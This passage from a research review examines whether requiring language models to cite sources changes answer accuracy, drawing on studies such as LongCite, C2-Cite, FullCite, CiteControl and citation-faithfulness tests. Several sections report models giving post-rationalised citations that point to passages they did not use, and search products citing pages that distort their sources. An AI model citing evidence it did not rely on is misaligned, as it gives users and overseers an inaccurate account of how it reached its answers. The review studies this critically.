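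The comparison with LongSFT is still informative, because the training answers were the same apart from the citations. Zhang and colleagues read pairs of replies, and one of the two reasons they give for the improvement is that training with citations taught the models to locate evidence. Asked whether Duke Energy and Affiliated Managers Group are both based in Massachusetts, LongSFT-9B attributed the other company's list of offices to Duke Energy and answered yes. LongCite-9B correctly placed Duke Energy in Charlotte, North Carolina. The citation came after that statement, so writing it can't have produced the right answer, and any help from citations here must have come during training.

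The other reason is that sentence numbers show a model which parts of the document its answer has already covered. This could work while the model is answering, because its earlier citations are part of its input. In one example, LongSFT-9B summarised mainly the opening of a report on the US Department of Homeland Security, while LongCite-9B's summary cited sentences as far into the report as number 261. The LongCite-9B summary was more complete, but not more accurate throughout. It listed 10 of 28 programmes as on track and "the remaining 14" as not, which adds up to only 24, the total given in the uncited summary.

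On the 50 mixed requests, LongSFT-9B scored 64.6 when it answered normally and 57.4 when given the one-example prompt for citations. LongCite-9B, which was trained to cite, scored 67.6 with citations. This fits the idea that an unfamiliar format causes much of the loss, though 50 requests are few. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the LongCite models score without citations, which would separate the effect of the training from that of writing the citations.

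### The opposite result on short passages

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, also compared training Llama 3 8B with and without citations, using a synthetic dataset called SynSciQA++. They tested the models on ALCE, where the input is a handful of short passages. The model trained on cited answers was less accurate than the one trained on uncited answers, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found.

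Yu and colleagues think that citation markers disrupt writing patterns the model learned earlier. In an ordinary model, "[3]" has little connection to the third passage, and it interrupts the text between two sentences. Their method, C2-Cite, makes "[3]" a single token. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and C2-Cite gives the marker the average embedding of all the tokens in passage 3, so it carries some of the passage's content. Training also encourages the model to attend to the marker when it generates the words that follow.

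All the versions in this table cite their sources. The figures are ALCE's accuracy scores:

| Version of Llama 3 8B | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt only | 38.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| Trained on SynSciQA++, ordinary markers | 41.2 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 22.1 |
| Full C2-Cite method | 48.8 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| C2-Cite without passage content in the markers | 40.9 | 9.6 | 8.5 | 19.7 |

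Replacing the special markers with ordinary ones lowered the score by 8 points on ASQA and 5 on QAMPARI. This is good evidence that a citation can affect the text that follows it, as the formula at the start of this section allows. It doesn't show that citing is better than not citing, since every version in the table includes citations. Yu and colleagues report a 17.4% improvement in correctness over an earlier trained system, but that system was less accurate than simple prompting. Compared with prompting, the average rose by about 10%, but accuracy on QAMPARI's list questions fell.

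Input length may explain why the two training studies disagree. In a long document, a model has to find the evidence and keep track of what it has covered, and sentence numbers could help with both. With a few short passages, the model has much less text to search, so the interruption may outweigh the benefit. This is only a guess, because the studies also used different training data and scoring.

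### Higher scores when the reply contains quotes

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes a system called FullCite, which puts a document number and a verbatim quote after every claim. The paper reports scores for the answers as well as the citation quality discussed in the previous section. It tests three versions of FullCite on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B. The first version only prompts the model to cite. The second repairs inexact quotes afterwards by finding the closest match in the document. The third constrains the model while it writes so that it can only produce valid citations.

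This table shows most of the results. The yes/no rows give an F1 score averaged over the "yes" and "no" answers, and the others give ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording.

| Dataset and question type | No citations | Prompted | Repaired quotes | Constrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioASQ (biomedicine), yes/no | 38.6 | 81.8 | 69.5 | 63.9 |
| BioASQ, single fact | 36.7 | 42.2 | 52.6 | 52.3 |
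| BioASQ, list | 30.7 | 41.8 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| BioASQ, summary | 27.0 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| ASQA, single fact | 12.5 | 26.7 | 15.3 | 12.5 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields), yes/no | 49.0 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| ExpertQA, list | 17.3 | 17.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| ExpertQA, summary | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 16.6 |

On BioASQ, the gains are much larger than anything LongCite found, but the scoring may produce many of them. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the reply and in the reference answer. In its usual form, the score is

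2 × (words in the shared series) ÷ (words in the reference + words in the reply)

Suppose the reference is "Members can book the Heron only on the day itself" and the reply is "Same day only." The longest series of words they share in the same order is one word long, so the score is 2 × 1 ÷ (10 + 3) ≈ 0.15. If the model also quotes line 3 of the notice, "Members can book boats in the south shed only on the day itself," the shared series grows to nine words and the score rises to 2 × 9 ÷ (10 + 16) ≈ 0.69, although the answer is the same.

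*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* doesn't specify whether the quotes were still in the replies at scoring. One sign that they were is that the version with repairs scored 10 points higher than the prompted version on BioASQ's single-fact questions, even though repairing a quote leaves the claim before it unchanged. The version with repairs also retries when a reply has an invalid citation, which could account for some of the difference.

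ROUGE-L can't explain the yes/no results, but the uncited baseline is suspiciously low. If 63% of the right answers were "yes", a program that always replied "yes" would score about 38.6, the same as the models without citations. The 43-point gain from prompting may therefore come more from how the models phrased their answers, or how the scorer parsed them, than from better use of the documents.

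The researchers caution that the models usually left citations out of their yes/no answers when only prompted. They cited a source in 36% of these replies on BioASQ, compared with over 90% in the two versions that enforce citations. Since the task is to give answers with sources, the researchers conclude that the high score with prompting alone reflects missing citations rather than good performance. Still, the figures suggest that enforcing citations lowers accuracy, as the score fell by 12 points with repaired quotes and by 18 with constrained writing.

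Enforcement also led to refusals. After three failed retries, the system replies that it can't answer from the documents. This happened for 42% of the ASQA questions with repaired quotes and 57% with constrained writing, which probably explains why most of the gain on ASQA disappeared.

### Citing sentences or paragraphs

If citations interfere with an answer, the size of the cited unit might matter, because a model that can cite only single sentences has to break a claim's support into pieces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, using the English part of LongCite's benchmark. They divided each document into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and kept the rest of the prompt the same. A citation to a longer block covers more text, so they compared citation quality only between statements that cited similar amounts.

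Citation quality was usually best with blocks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, moving from the smallest available blocks to the best size improved citation F1 by 2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 34% for GPT-OSS-20B, 70% for Llama 3.3 70B and 97% for GPT-OSS-120B. Short blocks were therefore most costly for the larger models, but the cost was in citation quality. Accuracy hardly changed. This table compares single-sentence blocks with the block size that gave each model its best citations overall:

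| Model | Best block size for citations | Change in citation F1 | Accuracy, single sentences | Accuracy, best block size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | +27.8% | 63.1 | 61.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | +58.8% | 56.4 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32 | +25.5% | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | +18.2% | 59.0 | 61.6 |

LongCite contains a similar result. GLM-4's correctness ratio was 95% whether it cited single sentences or blocks of 128 tokens.

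Wang and colleagues suggest that short units break the links between sentences that a model needs to combine information. In their example, one sentence names Alberic III and later ones explain how he is related to someone else. The model reasons its way to the right answer but cites only the sentence that names him, which doesn't support the claim.

The paper's detailed results give only limited support to the explanation that single sentences break up the evidence. Precision counts a block as relevant if any part of it is, so a longer block is more likely to count. Recall measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement, so it doesn't have this bias. If the explanation were right, recall should be worst for short blocks, but in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, it was highest with blocks of one or two sentences. Much of the advantage of paragraphs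 may therefore come from precision being more lenient toward longer blocks.

Wang and colleagues did not test answers without citations, so they can't show whether citing lowers accuracy at every block size. But their results make it unlikely that citing paragraphs instead of sentences would recover much of the accuracy loss that LongCite found.

### How much work the citations add

Citing could also lower accuracy because the model has to answer and cite at once, as Banerjee and colleagues suggested for the weaker open models. The number of citations roughly measures the extra work. *L-CiteEval* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on answering with citations across 11 tasks, with inputs of up to 48,000 tokens. GPT-4o averaged 1.7 citations per answer on multi-document questions and 22.9 per summary. In *LongCite*, the same model lost 8% of its score on HotpotQA and 25% on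 report summaries.

Doing more work doesn't always mean a large loss of accuracy, however. Claude 3 Sonnet lost only 2% on the report summaries, while GPT-4o lost far more, even though their citations were about as good across the benchmark, with F1 scores of 67.2 and 65.6 respectively. GPT-4o's summaries may have become shorter or less complete when every statement needed a reference, which would have lowered the scores it gave as the judge. The published scores don't separate omissions from errors.

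L-CiteEval has no uncited baseline either, so it can't measure how citing affects accuracy, but it scores answers and citations separately. On one set of questions about stories, GPT-4o's citation F1 fell from 62 to 33 when Tang and colleagues lengthened the inputs from at most 8,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 32,000. Its answer recall, the share of the reference answers' words that appeared in its replies, stayed about the same (63% and 65%). On multi-document questions, Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly equal answer recall (68% and 69%) but citation F1 scores of 16 and 42. These results agree with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that models can answer correctly with incomplete citations.

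Word-overlap scoring, which penalises long replies, could also make citing look more harmful than it is. In L-CiteEval, GPT-4o's replies to multi-document questions contained 87% of the words in the reference answers, but only 10% of the words in its replies were in the references. For ChatQA-2-70B, which wrote shorter answers, the figures were 56% and 35%. Combining the averages into an F1 score gives about 18 for GPT-4o and 43 for ChatQA-2-70B, so GPT-4o would rank far lower even though it included the right answer more often. Tang and colleagues attribute the low precision to supporting statements that the stronger models added to their answers.

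LongCite's ratios avoid this problem because GPT-4o judged the content of the answers with the citations removed. The lower scores GPT-4o gave to cited answers are therefore harder to dismiss than a drop in word overlap. A useful test would be to have the model put a meaningless number after every statement. If accuracy fell as much as it does with real citations, the interruption would be the likely cause. If it fell less, the rest of the loss would probably come from having to find a source for each statement.

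## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

If a model's answer is already determined before it finds a matching passage, asking for the passage can't have improved the answer. This is clearly the case when the citation comes last, but it can also be the case when the quotes come first, because the model may already be likely to give a particular answer before it writes anything, and may then quote passages that agree with that answer.

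Changing line 3 of the rowing club's notice would show only whether the answer depends on the document. To find out whether it depends on the quote, a tester would have to leave the notice unchanged, replace the quote in the model's reply with a different line, and let the model continue. An answer can depend on the document but not on the quote. For example, the model might answer from lines 3 and 5 and cite both, but give the same answer when it isn't asked for citations. Its citations would be faithful, but asking for them would not have improved the answer.

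Sometimes a model visibly answers before it finds or cites a supporting passage. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) describes an automatic check for search agents that propose the right answer before any retrieved text supports it. Human annotators confirmed this behaviour in 89 of 100 search records that the check had flagged, and found it in 3 of 100 that it had not flagged. Half the sample was flagged by design, so these numbers don't show how common the behaviour is. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* reports that, in tests of FullCite, the models also tended to open with a bare "yes" or "no" and cite a document only one or two sentences later.

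### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known test of citation faithfulness. It defines a citation as faithful if the model used the cited document to produce the claim and the document supports that claim. It uses the term "post-rationalisation" for cases where a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits.

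Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters, on Natural Questions, with five retrieved passages per question. The model first answered with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that it had cited, typically about four tokens long, added it to a different document, and ran the model again. One question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. They added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage for the actor's name, along with the two documents it had cited before.

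| Document that received the phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12% of 936) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57% of 476) |
| Cited before for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55% of 525) |

The paper's headline figure of 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, in the most susceptible group, counting only tests in which the phrase reappeared. With all 702 tests in the denominator, it would be 39%. The paper says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a share of the citations in current systems. But the experiment didn't alter the documents behind ordinary citations, so it doesn't show what fraction of those are unfaithful.

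It is also weak evidence of where the answers came from. In the Apollo Creed example, the model may well have read the name in the two original documents and then attached a third reference because the words matched. Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents could have supplied the answers. In the 273 cases behind the 57%, the model reproduced the phrase 57 times when it saw only the altered document and 111 times when it saw only the documents it had originally cited. So most of the altered documents were poor sources, but the check is noisy because the model often failed to reproduce the phrase even from the original documents.

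The result partly carries over to evidence written before the answer. Command R+ works in four steps: it lists the relevant documents, lists those it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and writes the answer again with citations. It therefore names its evidence in advance, but a stray phrase could still affect its final citations. It also didn't keep closely to its list, citing every listed document in 820 of about 1,430 answers and only some of them in 522, though the paper's text gives a lower rate of agreement than these counts. The test scored only the final citations, which the model adds after it has written an answer, so it can't show whether the earlier list influenced that answer. The model also never wrote out quotes.

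### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found much lower rates. They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence and added them to a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence. They allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the original one. They also counted every test, whether or not the phrase reappeared.

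The model switched its citation to the altered passage in 14.0% of tests on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which all use Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set of web passages. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

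They also ran a control without the added phrase, which shows that a raw rate can mislead. When they added the phrase to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages somewhere in the new answer 79 to 90% of the time. Without the phrase, the rate was 100%, because they had picked passages that the answer already cited, so the high raw rate doesn't show widespread post-rationalisation. For the main test, the control rate is essentially zero, since removing the phrase restores the original prompt.

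Khan and Bhuyan then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web passages. The study could have detected a change of about seven points, so a large improvement is unlikely. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, and here they had to answer from five fixed passages. At least in this setting, training a model to answer correctly more often doesn't seem to teach it to cite the passages it used.

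Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more innocent explanation for the moved citations. Once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer only from the passages has some reason to cite it. They haven't checked by hand how often this explanation applies.

### Removing the evidence, or changing the notes

Another approach is to remove the cited text and see whether the answer changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses this as a score for a claim *c* and a document *d*ᵢ:

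score = P(*c* | *d*ᵢ present) − P(*c* | *d*ᵢ removed)

If the score is zero, the model would have made the claim without the document. *DocTrace* (2026) reports a test of this kind for a system that collects evidence from long documents in a graph and reasons from it. Among questions the system had answered correctly, hiding the cited parts changed the answer in 264 of 319 cases (83%), while hiding the same number of uncited parts changed it in 30 of 313 (10%).

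This is good evidence that the system's answers depended on the passages it cited, and it makes it hard to defend a blanket claim that citations mostly have nothing to do with how a model reaches its answer. (The "evidence faithfulness" that Canedo measured doesn't test for this dependence.) But hiding the passage that contains the answer would also hurt a model that had never cited anything. The test therefore shows that the answers depend on the document, but evidence-first prompting works only if they also depend on the model quoting the passage first.

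*What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) comes closer to testing that. A model received a HotpotQA question, the evidence and, in most conditions, a written rationale. It then gave an answer and judged whether the evidence supported it. The researchers altered the rationale and left the evidence in place. There were 100 questions, and the last two columns compare each condition with the faithful rationale:

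| Rationale | Right answers | Answers that changed | Support judgements that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 68% | | |
| Harmless change | 66% | 3% | 1% |
| None | 64% | 14% | 4% |
| Names swapped | 63% | 13% | 60% |
| Conflicts with the answer | 60% | 22% | 50% |

Text that precedes an answer can influence it. Removing the rationale changed 14% of the answers, far more than a harmless change did. But some answers became right and others became wrong, and accuracy was only four points higher with a faithful rationale than with none, which could be chance on 100 questions. Most answers stayed the same even when the rationale contradicted the right answer, presumably because the model still had the evidence. The rationale was an explanation supplied to the model, not a quote, and a model's own quotes might influence its answers more or less than this.

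### Which parts of Llama 3.1 8B decide to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find out what triggers a citation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. The prompt told the model to cite the document if it was relevant and to answer from memory without a citation if it wasn't. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form.

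Their method is activation patching. An activation is a set of numbers that one part of the model computes for one token. The researchers copy an activation from one run into the other, let the model finish, and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, that part of the model carries information that matters for the behaviour. Here the behaviour is the choice between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They measure how strongly the model prefers the bracket and calculate

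score = (patched − irrelevant) ÷ (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the preference in that run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation into the irrelevant run raises the preference from −2 to 1, the score is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, so that activation restores half of the difference.

Many attention heads and other components contribute to citing, and no single one controls it. The behaviour is much easier to disrupt than to induce. Disrupting one particular head removed more than 60% of it, but individual heads typically restored only 10 to 30%.

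The most telling result came from swapping the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question's text is identical in both runs, but this swap alone is enough to restore or break the citation. "Uganda" also occurs in the document, where an early layer processes it, and later computation passes the result to the same word in the question. The activation there seems to carry a signal that the document mentions the same country. The activation at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that citing relies heavily on cues such as matching names, and that a separate process may produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

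The experiment supports the claim about names better than the claim about separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The design also favours name matching, because the relevant document shares a name with the question and the irrelevant one usually doesn't. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test. If the model cited that too, it would be relying on the name alone.

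### More right answers after strengthening the citing components

Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the output of the components they had found by a constant. On the simple questions, a factor of 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations but hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. However, the model gave its citation after its answer in this task, so the citations couldn't have improved the answers.

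They applied the same change, without adjusting it, to 6,808 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. The share of replies that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, and the share of right answers rose from 55% to 64%.

Completely correct citations can't account for most of the gain in accuracy. Nine points on 6,808 questions is about 610 more right answers, but only about 160 replies had exactly the right citations. Partly correct citations also became more common and could have helped, as could replies that named their source in an unapproved format, such as "from Document 1", which the scoring didn't count.

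Another explanation seems at least as likely. Components that help a model detect that a document matches a question probably also help it use the document, so strengthening them could improve both the answer and the citation without either affecting the other. The change might also make replies longer, and a longer reply is more likely to contain the right words. Van Dort and Heuss don't report a comparison on HotpotQA in which they strengthened the same number of randomly chosen components, which would show whether the effect is specific to the ones they chose.

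An experiment could separate these explanations by strengthening the components while preventing the model from writing citations. If accuracy still rose to 64%, the written citations could not have caused the increase. Even then, the result would come from editing the internals of one small model, which a prompt can't do.

### Right answers without complete citations

Models give post-rationalised citations, which point to passages they didn't use, and also leave out passages they probably did use. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, call it a citation failure when the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete. They count wrong answers separately, as response failures, because no citation could support them.

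The CiteControl benchmark gives a model about 20 documents and a question, and records which documents the answer requires. In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004. A model that gives the date but cites only the second document has left out half of the evidence.

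The tests covered 18 models, with three worked examples in the prompt. When one document was enough, every model with at least three billion parameters cited it in more than 95% of its right answers. Questions that required several documents were harder. The table covers MuSiQue, which uses Wikipedia, and NeoQA, which uses invented news articles. "Evidence cited" is the average share of the required documents that the model cited when it answered correctly.

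| Model | MuSiQue: right answers | MuSiQue: evidence cited | NeoQA: right answers | NeoQA: evidence cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.4% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4% | 76.1% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63.8% | 74.2% | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.6% | 87.0% | 96.1% | 93.8% |

NeoQA's questions are about invented news articles, whose contents models can't have learned in training. If a model answers a two-step question correctly but cites only one of the two documents it needs, it probably used the other as well, although it may have guessed, since the questions are multiple choice. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that a model ignored the passage. Models that answered correctly in Banerjee and colleagues' tests may likewise have used lines they didn't cite.

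The missing documents were usually those for the earlier steps. Models were best at citing the document that contains the answer's words, as one would expect if they choose citations by matching words. They also cited almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where the answer has no words to match, though they could still have matched names from the question, as Llama 3.1 8B did with "Uganda". But a search program that looks only for shared words found the right document for just 68% of these questions, so the models were probably doing more than matching words.

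Buchmann and Gurevych expected models to cite less well when their training data already contained the answer, because they would rely less on the documents. The effect varied between models on the single-document questions, but on MuSiQue the models cited better. This may be because a model that already knows the answer can more easily find documents that fit it. If so, some of the highest-scoring citations on MuSiQue are the least faithful ones, and the score doesn't measure this because it only compares the cited documents with the required ones.

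In CiteControl, models that answered better also tended to cite better, with a correlation of 0.745 across models and tasks. Individual models usually cited more completely on questions they got right. Qwen3-32B, for instance, cited 62.5% of the required documents across all MuSiQue questions and 76.1% when its answer was right. Neither pattern shows that citing improves answers, since stronger models do both better and easier questions make both easier. CiteControl also has no condition without citations to compare against.

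### Citations in search products

Products that search the web can also err in their choice of pages. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, sent 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations to evaluate. GPT-4o mini compared each citing sentence with the cited page, and its ratings agreed well with human annotators' ratings.

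Of the citations, 30.6% were judged to distort their source, and in most of those cases the claim wasn't on the page at all. The type of source was unsuitable for 27.1% of citations, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. Models that did better on one measure often did worse on the other. A Claude Haiku model had the lowest rate of distortion, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its sources were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%.

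Depending on the model, 71 to 96% of replies had at least one citation that distorted its source, came from an unsuitable type of source, or had a purpose at odds with the question. The paper describes this as up to 96% of users seeing at least one misleading citation, but the figures count replies, not users. Many of these replies had a lot of citations, and a reply was counted even if only one in a dozen was flawed.

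Seo and colleagues didn't score whether the answers were right, and they had no comparison replies produced without searching or citing. The audit therefore can't show whether citations made answers more or less accurate. An answer can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. On one question, about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but their citations differed in accuracy. None of the citations from Anthropic's models distorted the source, while 80 to 100% of those from Google's and Perplexity's did.

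### Why readers may not notice

Most readers never find out which kind of citation they have. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Depending on the group, each answer had no citations, one or five. For some groups, the citations were links that a web search had found for the answer, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions.

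Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Participants checked the links on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over the citation number to see the web address. Those who checked gave lower trust ratings, perhaps because people who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their detailed results support this only weakly. In their regression, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random links lowered it by 0.27, a net gain of about 0.13 over no citations. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.09, so this gain could easily be chance. When participants had checked the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

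This experiment doesn't measure accuracy either, because nobody scored the answers. The search for links began only after GPT-4 had finished writing, so better answers can't explain the extra trust.
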